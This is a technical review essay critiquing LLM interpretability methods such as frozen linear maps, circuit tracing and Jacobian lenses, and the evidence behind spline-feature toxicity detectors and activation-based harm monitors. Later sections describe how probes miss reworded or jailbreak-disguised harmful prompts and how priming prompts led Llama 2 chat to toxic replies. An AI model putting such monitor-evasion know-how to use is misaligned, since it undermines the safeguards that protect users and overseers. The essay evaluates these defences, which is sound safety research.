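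Golden then took the singular value decomposition of each matrix, which gives the input directions the matrix acts on (the right singular vectors), the output directions it maps them to (the left singular vectors), and how much it scales each one (the singular values). For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The left singular vectors decoded to candidate next words such as "most" and "first". The right singular vectors decoded to prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to other words with no clear relation to the prompt.

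Weaker singular vectors often represented related ideas. For 38 of 100 short phrases, Qwen 3 4B's weaker vectors decoded to some non-English words, mostly Chinese. After "The broken", they decoded to the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. In Qwen 3 14B, vectors from intermediate layers became readable by about layer 25.

Each matrix had a few singular values that were much larger than the rest. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For the first token, the stable rank averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B over the 100 phrases. Golden concludes that language models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces and that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation.

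That conclusion needs another step. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

has a stable rank of 1.01, yet it sends the input $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ entirely through its smaller singular value. The stable rank describes the matrix without regard to the embedding it multiplies. To show that a few directions suffice, one has to rebuild the output from those directions alone and measure the error.

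The only intervention was a pilot steering test. Golden computed the frozen map from the input to an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B's continuation placed the bridge in the Grand Canyon, and Gemma 3 12B's described it as a Broadway show.

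Golden takes the steering as confirmation that the matrices capture semantic content, but three examples are weak evidence, and a simpler explanation is possible. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends most inputs to multiples of one direction, so applying it resembles adding a fixed steering vector, an established technique that doesn't require a linear map of the model. Steering with the matrix would have to work better than adding such a vector to show that the rest of the matrix matters.

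### Why exact reconstruction is weak evidence

Llama 3.2 3B has embeddings of length 3,072. For a single token, reproducing the output imposes 3,072 equations on a matrix with about 9.4 million entries. Adding any matrix $N$ with $Nx^* = 0$ to a solution gives another solution. With eight tokens, the matrix has about 75 million entries, still constrained by only 3,072 equations.

One solution requires no knowledge of the network beyond its output:

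$$J = \frac{y^*\, {x^*}^\top}{\|x^*\|^2}.$$

The trivial matrix reconstructs $y^*$ exactly and has a stable rank of 1. Its left singular vector points along $y^*$, so it decodes to the predicted token, and its right singular vector points along the embedding, so it decodes to the input token. For a longer prompt, one can give each token such a matrix and divide by the number of tokens. Near-zero error, low rank and a top singular vector that decodes to the prediction can therefore be obtained without examining the model's internals. The related words in Golden's weaker singular vectors are better evidence, because the trivial matrix has none.

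Freezing uses the model's weights, but it doesn't determine a unique matrix either. For example, the gated unit $\mathrm{SiLU}(u_1)\,u_2$ outputs 1.462 at $u = (1, 2)$.

| Factor held constant | Resulting row | Row times $(1,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{SiLU}(u_1)$, as Golden does | $(0,\ 0.731)$ | 1.462 |
| $\sigma(u_1)\,u_2$ | $(1.462,\ 0)$ | 1.462 |
| average of the two rows above | $(0.731,\ 0.366)$ | 1.462 |
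| none (true gradient) | $(1.855,\ 0.731)$ | 3.317 |

Golden's choice attributes the output entirely to $u_2$, and the opposite choice to $u_1$. Both reconstructions are exact. Analyzing a Llama model this way requires making the choice for every hidden unit in every layer, and the singular vectors depend on it.

Golden also plots the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction, which is far from the output. The plot shows that the Jacobian needs an offset to reproduce the output, while the frozen map doesn't. This comparison favours the frozen map less than it seems to, because a smooth function's linear approximation normally includes an offset. With the offset, $y^* + J(x - x^*)$ equals $y^*$ at $x = x^*$ for any matrix $J$.

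A ReLU network without biases doesn't require this choice, because within a region $MDW$ is both the frozen map and the Jacobian. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and differentiating $f(cx) = c f(x)$ with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives $J(x)\,x = f(x)$. Golden started from image denoisers of this kind.

RMSNorm does not follow this rule. If we ignore the small $\epsilon$, rescaling its input leaves its output unchanged, so its Jacobian times its input is zero. The frozen map applied to the same input returns the full output.

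### The missing softmax term

Attention shows how far the two matrices can differ. Take the earlier example with the single-number tokens 0 and $t$, but replace the 0 with $s$. The second token's scores are $st$ and $t^2$, and its output is

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\, t, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(t^2 - st).$$

At $s = 1$ and $t = 2$, the scores are 2 and 4, the weights are 0.119 and 0.881, and the output is 1.881. The frozen map is the row of weights, $(0.119,\ 0.881)$, which reproduces the output: $0.119\cdot 1 + 0.881\cdot 2 = 1.881$.

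The true derivatives include the movement of the weights. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives the formula as part of a lemma: if the scores change at rates $\Delta_j$, each weight changes at the rate $\alpha_j(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the rates under the attention weights. Freezing therefore drops the term

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)\, v_j,$$

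where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. When $s$ increases, only the first score changes, at the rate $t = 2$. The first weight grows at the rate 0.210 and the other shrinks equally fast. Multiplied by the values 1 and 2, these changes contribute $-0.210$. The true derivative with respect to $s$ is $0.119 - 0.210 = -0.091$, and the full Jacobian is $(-0.091,\ 1.196)$. The frozen map has the wrong sign for the first token, because it misses that raising $s$ draws attention away from the larger value.

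| Increase in $s$ | Actual change in output | Frozen map | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $-0.008$ | $+0.012$ | $-0.009$ |
| 0.2 | $-0.015$ | $+0.024$ | $-0.018$ |
| 1.0 | $+0.119$ | $+0.119$ | $-0.091$ |

Halving a small step cuts the Jacobian's error to roughly a quarter but only halves the frozen map's, so the frozen map does not become reliable even for tiny steps. For large steps, neither matrix is guaranteed to be accurate. The frozen map is exact in the last row because both tokens equal 2 there, so the weights don't affect the result.

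The dropped term is also zero when every score changes by the same amount, or when one token has all the weight. Freezing the weights therefore introduces no error inside a hard-attention region.

Golden acknowledges that the frozen map changes drastically a short distance from the input, but argues that behaviour between embeddings doesn't matter because prompts are made of discrete tokens. However, an explanation of why a model predicted "most" usually implies something about what it would have predicted after a different word. Replacing a word changes the attention weights, gates and scales together, while the frozen map keeps them fixed.

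### Freezing as a way to divide credit

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. A simple one, Gradient × Input, multiplies each input entry by the output's derivative with respect to it. In a ReLU network without biases, these products add up to the output. In the attention example, the products are $-0.091$ and $2.392$, which add up to $2.301$, but the output is $1.881$.

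*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the components that make the total wrong. It treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants, then computes Gradient × Input as usual. The contributions in the example become 0.119 and 1.762, which add up to the correct total.

This is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's value backwards through a network and is meant to preserve the total at each layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes an identity rule for activation functions that passes the relevance through unchanged. For GELU and SiLU, this rule is the same as freezing the gate. Later implementations are closer to a frozen map of the whole model, because early ones left out the activations in the feed-forward layers.

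*HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, still uses this recipe. It detaches the normalisation denominators and attention weights, uses the identity rule for GELU, and stops if it finds an unfrozen normalisation layer. However, it applies a modified rule to linear layers, so its scores are not simply a frozen map times the input.

Requiring the token contributions to sum to the output rules out explanations that attribute more or less than the whole output to the input, but the split between tokens can still wrongly predict how the output changes when a token changes. In the example, freezing assigns the first token a contribution of $+0.119$, but raising that token lowers the output.

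### Circuit tracing at Anthropic

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze less of the model than Golden does. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed, but replace the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the feed-forward outputs using a small number of active units. These units are called features, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. The connections between features are then linear, and a matrix of derivatives through the frozen parts gives the strength of each one. The features keep their activation thresholds, so the model as a whole remains nonlinear.

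With no freezing, replacing parts of an 18-layer model with its largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. The researchers therefore add error terms for a fixed prompt to correct what the transcoder missed. The resulting "local replacement model" matches every activation and output of the original exactly on that prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues state that this match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They also compare the local model to a Taylor approximation. This comparison is generous, because a Taylor approximation has the correct slope at its centre and a model with frozen attention may not. Their perturbation experiments, which push the original model in a feature's direction and compare the effects with those the graph implies, provide more useful evidence. The effects generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

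*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how error terms can hide a failure. It edited one fact in a language model and kept using the transcoder trained on the unedited version. The replacement score measures how much of the path from prompt to output runs through features instead of error terms. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while a more lenient completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. The error terms had absorbed what the transcoder could no longer model, so checking for exact agreement with the output would not have revealed the failure.

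Freezing attention also leaves some influences out of the graph. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which their method does not explain. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same freezing, states that the direct effects are exact but exclude a feature's effect on attention patterns.

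*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to Gemma 3 4B and describes the model as becoming "locally linear around that input", although this is true only of the frozen copy. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up at Anthropic, explains the attention patterns themselves in terms of pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs.

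### How far does a linear map reach?

Most measurements from 2026 use true Jacobians, with nothing frozen. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) computed the Jacobian of each block of Gemma 2 2B for the last token's vector at 50 different inputs. It then compared the output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most across inputs, rating their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about one concept, similarity in the middle layers was around 0.5.

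A high score means that two Jacobians share their dominant directions, but not necessarily that one can predict the other's outputs. A practical test by Skifstad and colleagues is more persuasive. They computed one Jacobian per layer at an average activation and reused it to steer the model on new prompts. Toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 0.18%, and to 0.80% with a controller that had the same targets but no Jacobians. Both controllers made the text less predictable to another language model by a similar amount.

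The approximation gets worse over many layers. On a Llama model, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.81 between the actual effects of activation changes and the effects predicted from first derivatives. The errors were largest for changes in early layers. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports that a Jacobian estimated from a single image is noisy even when the text prompt stays the same, and attributes this to a response that resembles a smoothed step. Janiak and colleagues saw the same shape when they moved residual vectors between prompts.

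Averaging over inputs is one way to deal with the noise. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages true Jacobians over many prompts and positions to read out what an intermediate vector disposes the model to say. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain what such an average means. If the inputs $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution, then

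$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

and the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit to $f$ over the whole distribution. This criterion picks out a single matrix, which exact reconstruction at one prompt cannot do.

But the average matrix no longer reproduces any particular output exactly, and real activations are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues measured both sources of error in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the starting layer gets closer to the output. A linear approximation is therefore least accurate for a map from the input embeddings to the final layer, which spans every block.

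## Do features computed from the regions detect toxic text?

Region boundaries can describe an input even when the map between them is not affine. Balestriero and colleagues condensed the boundaries in each layer of a language model into seven statistics, the spline features, and trained simple classifiers on them to recognise toxic text. Their best classifier scored 99.18 out of 100, but it could succeed on this test partly by recognising where a text came from. The score fell to 89.80 when clean comments were added from the same website as many of the toxic ones.

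### Seven numbers per layer

The spline features need only the gate projection of a gated layer. Let $u_t$ be the normalised vector of token $t$ as it enters the feed-forward layer, and let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the gate vectors. Each token gets two numbers:

$$p_t = \frac1n\,\#\{k : g_k\cdot u_t > 0\}, \qquad d_t = \min_k \frac{|g_k\cdot u_t|}{\|g_k\|}.$$

For each token $t$, $p_t$ is the share of neurons with a positive gate pre-activation, and $d_t$ is the distance from the token to the nearest switching hyperplane. Four of the seven features summarise $p_t$ over all the tokens in the text, and the other three summarise $d_t$.

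For example, take the three-neuron network without its bias, with gate vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Let the text have two tokens, $u_1 = (1, 1)$ and $u_2 = (1.4, -0.2)$. Both have length $\sqrt2$, as they would after RMSNorm with a gain of 1.

| | Pre-activations | Share positive | Distances to the three lines | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1.41 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 1.4, −0.2, 1.2 | 0.667 | 1.4, 0.2, 0.85 | 0.2 |

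The seven features are then:

| Feature | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean of $p_t$ | 0.833 |
| 2 | minimum of $p_t$ | 0.667 |
| 3 | maximum of $p_t$ | 1 |
| 4 | standard deviation of $p_t$ | 0.236 |
| 5 | minimum of $d_t$ | 0.2 |
| 6 | mean of $d_t$ | 0.6 |
| 7 | standard deviation of $d_t$ | 0.566 |

The standard deviations divide by the number of tokens minus one, which is the default in the software the researchers used.

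The definition of the features does not depend on the activation function or the second projection, so they are well defined for Llama and Mistral. Each layer has seven features, which gives $7 \times 32 = 224$ for 32-layer models such as Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and 560 for Llama2-70B, which has 80 layers.

The paper's printed code for feature 3 mistakenly computes the minimum of $p_t$ again instead of the maximum, so anyone who copies it gets only six different features per layer.

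The features also leave out which region a token is in. They measure how many neurons are on and how close the nearest one is to switching. If the second token were $(-0.2, 1.4)$, its sign pattern would be 011 instead of 101, but all seven features would stay the same. Black and colleagues wanted to group tokens by which neurons were on, but these features don't include that information.

### The main result

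The test set, Omni-Toxic, combines several collections. The clean samples include 20,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection for training language models, and 15,000 questions from Dolly, a set of questions and instructions with answers. Some of the toxic samples are Wikipedia comments that human raters labelled for toxicity, taken from the Jigsaw dataset. For the rest, Balestriero and colleagues inserted a toxic sentence at a random position in each of the same 20,000 Pile documents. These sentences came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of statements about minority groups.

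They trained a logistic regression or a random forest on 70% of the data, using the software's default settings, and tested it on the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic sample higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is given here as a percentage, so guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

| Detector | AUC | Time per sample |
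|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B features, all layers, linear | 99.18 | 0.061 s |
| Mistral-7B features, all layers, linear | 98.45 | 0.066 s |
| Llama2-7B features, first 3 layers, random forest | 94.68 | 0.005 s |
| Mistral-7B features, first 3 layers, random forest | 93.73 | 0.006 s |
| Six existing toxicity classifiers | 65.20 to 82.08 | 0.005 to 0.017 s |

The three-layer Llama2 classifier's score is 95.68 in the paper's text but 94.68 in the table. The text also puts the classifier 12.6 points ahead of the best existing one, which matches the table's score. The features were also tested on Mistral-7B, which had not had Llama 2's safety training, to check that they do not depend on that training.

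The three-layer version is fast because it runs only the first three layers of the language model. Computing all 224 features takes a full pass through the model, but this adds almost no time if the model is going to process the prompt anyway.

The comparison with existing classifiers is uneven because the spline classifiers were trained on 70% of this collection, while the six others were public models fine-tuned on other data, mostly short comments. These six are versions of small language models such as RoBERTa, which accepts at most 512 tokens. A single toxic sentence in the middle of a long patent or court opinion is an unusual input for them, and some of the sentences would fall beyond that limit.

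### Clean comments lower the score by nine points

Balestriero and colleagues describe the clean half of the dataset as also containing the non-toxic Jigsaw comments. According to a caption in their appendix, however, the headline evaluation omitted them. The appendix repeats the test with those comments included:

| Classifier on Llama2-7B features | Without clean Jigsaw comments | With clean Jigsaw comments |
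|---|---|---|
| Linear, all training labels | 99.18 | 89.80 |
| Linear, 5% of training labels | – | 87.82 |
| Random forest, all training labels | – | 89.15 |
| Random forest, 5% of training labels | – | 71.50 |

The linear classifier's score for Mistral-7B fell from 98.45 to 88.14 on this harder version. The appendix gives no scores on it for the six existing classifiers, although several were trained on Jigsaw comments and would probably do better there.

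Without the clean comments, every Jigsaw comment in the test is toxic, so a classifier could label all of them correctly by learning to recognize Wikipedia comments.

Balestriero and colleagues have another explanation. They plotted the features in two dimensions and saw that toxic and clean texts separated much less clearly once the clean comments were included. They attribute this to a large amount of mislabelling in Jigsaw. Suppose a detector always judged the text correctly. If a share $\eta$ of the samples labelled clean were really toxic, and a share $\rho$ of those labelled toxic were really clean, its AUC would be

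$$1 - \frac{\eta + \rho}{2}.$$

An AUC of 89.80 would require $\eta + \rho$ to be about 20%. The labels can't be that unpredictable, because the best entry in the Kaggle competition for which the Jigsaw data was released scored 98.85. Mislabelling therefore can't explain the whole nine-point drop, though it may account for a point or so.

### The features identify the source of a text

The same paper contains strong evidence that the features can be used to identify a text's source. In a separate experiment, Balestriero and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of seven collections a text came from: computer code, mathematical exercises, legal documents, biomedical abstracts, patents, Dolly questions or non-toxic Jigsaw comments. The average AUC was above 98. With Llama2-7B features and a linear classifier, the AUC was 100 for mathematics, 99.76 for code, 99.63 for Dolly and 99.33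 for the Jigsaw comments.

With 1% of the training labels (1,564 texts, including just one from the smallest collection), the AUC fell only to 98.60 for code and 98.18 for Dolly. Features from the first few layers did almost as well as those from the whole model. Each of the seven features was informative on its own, though the minimum distance did slightly worse than the others.

Balestriero and colleagues present this as evidence that the features capture abstract knowledge in the model. Differences in characters and vocabulary between code, patents and exam-style arithmetic explain the result at least as well, since the early layers of a language model still largely reflect the individual tokens. A classifier that counted words would also do well on this task.

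The result also undermines the paper's argument for its toxicity detector. Balestriero and colleagues point out that toxic samples tend to come from poorly monitored websites, so a large model trained on them may learn to recognise the website. They expect a linear classifier with 224 inputs to be more robust because it has fewer parameters. But a small classifier can still rely on a text's source if its inputs contain that information, and the source can be identified almost perfectly from these inputs.

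We can estimate how high a classifier could score on the headline test using only each sample's source. We assume that half the toxic samples are Jigsaw comments and half are altered Pile documents, and that the classifier ranks Jigsaw comments highest, then Pile documents, then Dolly questions.

- A toxic Jigsaw comment outranks every clean sample.
- An altered Pile document outranks the Dolly questions, which are 43% of the clean samples, and ties with the clean Pile documents, which are the other 57%. This gives it an AUC of about 71.

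The average is about 86, which is higher than any of the six existing classifiers achieved.

A document's source alone doesn't explain the remaining 13 points. Under the same assumption, an overall AUC of 99.18 means the features separate altered Pile documents from unaltered ones with an AUC of at least 97. The features evidently respond to the inserted sentence or to something else that changed when it was inserted.

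That is still different from responding to toxicity. A casual statement about an ethnic group would stand out in a patent whether it was hostile or friendly. ToxiGen also contains benign statements about the same groups, so inserting those into the clean copies would have been a simple control. The insertion may have left other traces. For example, splitting a document at its spaces and rejoining it can remove line breaks and indentation, which would make every altered code file recognisable.

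The high score is also surprising because a 20-token sentence makes up only 2% of a 1,000-token document, and four of the seven features are means or standard deviations over all the tokens. Balestriero and colleagues also truncated every text after 1,024 tokens. If they inserted the sentences before truncating, a sentence placed at random in a 4,096-token document would be removed three times out of four, leaving a sample labeled toxic but identical to its clean original.

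### Length affects the features

Dolly questions are short, Jigsaw comments are usually longer, and many Pile documents fill the whole window. Several of the features change with length even if nothing else about the text changes.

Llama puts the same special token at the start of every text. Because that token can attend only to itself, its vector is the same in every text, and so is its share of positive pre-activations. Call this share $a$, and suppose that the other $T-1$ tokens all have the share $b$. Feature 1 is then $b + (a-b)/T$, and feature 4 is exactly

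$$\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt T}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$, feature 4 is 0.063 for a text of 10 tokens and 0.0063 for one of 1,000. Variation among real tokens makes the relationship between the feature and text length less exact, but a classifier has a separate value of the feature from each of 32 layers.

Feature 5 depends on the number of tokens in the text because it is a minimum over them. If the 11,008 gate vectors in a Llama2-7B layer pointed in random directions, a normalised vector of length 17, the average that Gupta and colleagues measured, would typically be about 0.27 from any one hyperplane but only about 0.00003 from the nearest. Taking the minimum again over $T$ independent tokens divides that smaller distance by about $T$, so the value for a text of 1,000 tokens would be about a hundredth of the value for a text of 10.

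The paper has no test that matches texts by length and no classifier that uses length alone, so it is unclear how much of the 99.18 or of the domain result comes from length.

### What happens within a single source

The Jigsaw challenge avoids most of these problems, since all its comments come from Wikipedia. Raters gave each comment up to six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. The challenge scores a detector by its average AUC over the six. An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, reports these averages for linear classifiers:

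| Training labels used | Llama2-7B features | Mistral-7B features |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77.62 | 74.04 |
| 5% | 82.71 | 81.37 |
| 10% | 86.30 | 86.09 |
| 100% | 91.61 | 91.76 |

With all the labels, the Llama2-7B features reached an AUC of 96.29 for severe toxicity but only 88.49 for the broad "toxic" label. For threats, which are rare in the data, the AUC rose from 65.53 with 2% of the labels to 91.87 with all of them.

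The features contain information about toxicity when toxic and clean comments come from the same source. A few summary statistics that ignore which neurons are on can rank a toxic comment above a clean one about nine times out of ten. Length could still contribute if abusive comments tend to be shorter, but this result is stronger evidence than the headline figure. It is also well below the best Kaggle entry's score of 98.85.

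In the version presented at ICML 2024, Balestriero and colleagues report a much higher figure for the Jigsaw challenge, 99.88, and compare it with the Kaggle result. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their evidence.

By the formula above, a detector that always judged the text correctly could reach 99.88 only if the two error rates in the labels added up to 0.24% or less. Yet the researchers describe the labelling as highly noisy and list comments that were labelled clean despite containing obvious abuse. A classifier can score higher than an always-correct detector if it predicts some of the errors that the raters made consistently. But the researchers use the classifier's disagreements with the labels as evidence that the labels are wrong, and those disagreements would be poor evidence if the classifier had learned to predict the raters' errors.

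The 99.88 figure also conflicts with the appendix. If the features separated toxic from clean Jigsaw comments that well, adding the clean comments to the main test should have reduced performance only slightly, because toxic and clean Pile documents were already easy to separate and the features distinguish Jigsaw comments from Pile documents almost perfectly. A single linear score might not be able to combine these distinctions, but a random forest could, and it reached only 89.15. The 2023 averages of about 92 are close to the appendix's 89.80, so an AUC of about 90 is the more credible estimate when toxic and clean text come from the same source.

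### Comparisons that are missing

Balestriero and colleagues did not compare the spline features with a plain activation probe, a classifier trained directly on the model's internal vectors. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains a simple one by averaging one layer's vectors over all the tokens of a generated reply and fitting a logistic regression to the result. For Llama2-7B, this method would give 4,096 numbers per layer instead of the seven spline features. If the probe did no better than the spline features, that would support the idea that the region boundaries isolate something useful, but if it did much better, the features would mainly be a way to save memory.

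Another useful control would be to use random hyperplanes, which would test whether the positions of the learned boundaries matter or only the vectors that the rest of the model has computed. A token's vector is equally likely to fall on either side of a random hyperplane through the origin. With 11,008 of them, $p_t$ would therefore be close to 0.5 for every token, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. In the trained gates of LLaMA-2, Wu and colleagues found that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU were negative, so the learned boundaries may contribute a lot to features 1 to 4. Their contribution to the distances is less clear, because the nearest of thousands of boundaries is always very close.

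A third comparison would be with a classifier that sees only the words. Later studies of activation probes made this comparison, and it changed their conclusions.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the toxicity results. Later work on spline theory, such as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), cites the paper.

Even if the AUC of 99.18 is sound, it doesn't show whether the detector would be practical. Hu, Piet and colleagues point out in *Toxicity Detection for Free* that toxic prompts are rare in real use, so a detector is practical only if it seldom raises a false alarm. They found that leading detectors catch few toxic prompts at low false-alarm rates. A detector with this weakness can still have a high AUC, because the AUC averages over all false-alarm rates. If a detector flags 1% of clean texts and catches a share $c$ of toxic ones, its AUC is at most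 $1 - 0.01(1-c)$. An AUC of 99.18 therefore guarantees only that $c$ is at least 18%. Even if the detector catches every toxic prompt, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives about ten false alarms for each one when one prompt in 1,000 is toxic.

### Prompts that lead to toxic replies

The paper's experiment on toxic generation uses the attention weights instead of the spline features. It measures the intrinsic dimension of attention, which is the number of tokens whose weight exceeds a tenth of the largest weight. Balestriero and colleagues gave Llama 2's chat model 24 prompts, each containing one of two hostile sentences about an ethnic or religious group, either alone or after other sentences.

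| Text before the hostile sentence | Prompts | Prompt length in tokens | Intrinsic dimension | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or unrelated remarks | 16 | 22 to 87 | 68 to 100 | never toxic |
| Harmless facts about the same group | 8 | 46 to 127 | 123 to 152 | always toxic |

Unlike prompt length, the intrinsic dimension separates the two kinds of reply perfectly. The researchers suspect that safety training covers only a small part of the space of possible vectors, and that a higher dimension lets a prompt reach parts the training missed.

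The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation. The model attends more between sentences about one group, which raises the count. Those sentences also make the prompt read like the start of a hostile essay, which the model then continues. After unrelated remarks about the weather and a dog, the model often treated the prompt as a list of sentences to classify. On this explanation, both differences come from the topic, so a fair test would need prompts that stay on the topic without raising the dimension, and more than two hostile sentences.

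### Where activation-based detectors stand

Since 2025, most work in this area has used the activation vectors themselves. Much of it aims to detect harmful requests, such as asking how to commit a crime, which need not contain toxic language. These detectors work well on tests that resemble their training data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports high accuracy for lightweight probes on a range of safety benchmarks. Their main advantage is that they need little extra computation, since the model already produces the vectors. The paper cites measurements in which a separate guard model, which reads the text before or after the main model does, adds between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn.

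*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) includes linear probes in a defence designed for deployed models. The probes take vectors from several layers and score a reply as the model generates it. A single alarm blocks the rest of the reply, so the method smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens to keep an isolated spike from triggering an alarm.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) detects toxicity with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to approximate each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It ranks the features by how much more often they are active on toxic text than on other text, and keeps at most the top ten in a layer. On English text, this method achieved an F1 score above 0.90 without training another classifier. Like the spline features, the selected features reduce a layer to a few numbers, but each number corresponds to a dictionary feature that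 a researcher can inspect.

Performance drops when the test data differs from the training data. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trained classifiers on RealToxicityPrompts and tested them on ToxiGen, whose statements often contain no offensive words. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.62%, while a method that tracks how the vector moves from layer to layer scored 84.23%.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found far larger drops in accuracy when they trained probes for harmful requests on one pair of datasets and tested them on others. The probes used the last token's vector in the last layer and were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one set of harmful questions detected 29.0% of the harmful prompts in a second set and 41.7% in a third. With different training questions, the figures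 were 7.5% and 15.2%.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, so that a request for bomb-making instructions became one about bread. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged about 80% of these harmless versions. When the researchers reworded them to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy recovered to 96% or more. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

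A classifier that only counted words and word pairs nearly matched the probes on the original data, with most scores above 95%. The clean datasets in that data included Dolly, which Omni-Toxic also uses. High scores against Dolly questions are therefore weak evidence that a detector recognizes harmful meaning, whether or not it uses regions.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 38 activation-based detectors on 15 models against two kinds of classifier that use only the text. One kind weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF). The other uses a sentence embedding, which is a single vector that a small pretrained model computes from each text. All the detectors and classifiers were trained on the same examples.

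On prompts like the training data, every activation-based detector had an AUC of at least 99.8, but the word-based classifier also reached 96 to 98. Mishra and colleagues then used prompts whose wording pointed the wrong way. Some were harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments or disguised as jailbreaks, while others were harmless requests with a violent-sounding word or two. The detectors in this table read the model at the end of the user's request:

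| Detector, trained on 2,000 examples per class | AUC on reworded prompts | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard (compares a prompt with the average harmful and harmless vectors) | 65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 80.9 | 31.5% |
| Word-based classifier | 75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | 79.4 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 81.1 | 34.9% |

The last column gives the share of harmful prompts each detector caught when its false alarm rate matched that of the model's own refusals, typically 4.5% of harmless prompts. The models refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts. The linear probe did about as well as sentence embeddings, and neither clearly improved on using the model's refusals to detect harmful prompts.

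Latent Guard worked better when it read the vector just before the model's reply, catching 43.9%. But its score there mostly tracked whether the model would refuse, which makes it a poor independent check. Part of the gain also came from how the researchers recorded refusals. They searched replies for standard phrases, so they missed refusals worded differently. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

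The activations had one clear advantage at the end of the request, on harmful prompts wrapped in persuasive arguments. There, the linear probe's AUC was 11 points higher than that of the linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and the interval for the difference was above zero for all 15 models. Probes trained on many examples were also better at not flagging harmless requests that sound alarming. But when Mishra and colleagues used those requests to set the flagging threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, while the models refused only 4%.

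## What does the density of boundaries show in trained transformers?

Every input to a wide layer is close to some boundary, so the number of boundaries near an input gives a better idea of how quickly the network's behaviour changes there than the distance to the nearest one. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) introduced such a count, called local complexity, in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They found that it falls around the data late in training, at about the time networks become more robust to adversarial examples.

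### Counting the boundaries near an input

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose $P$ random directions at right angles to one another and a small radius $r$. Moving from the input by $r$ forwards and backwards along each direction gives a frame of $2P$ points.
2. Compute every first-layer neuron's pre-activation at all of these points. If a neuron is positive at some points and negative at others, its boundary cuts the frame, and the count goes up by one.
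3. Pass the points through the layer and do the same with the next layer's neurons.
4. Add up the counts from all the layers.

Humayun and colleagues usually used 25 directions and a radius of 0.005, and averaged the count over about 1,000 inputs.

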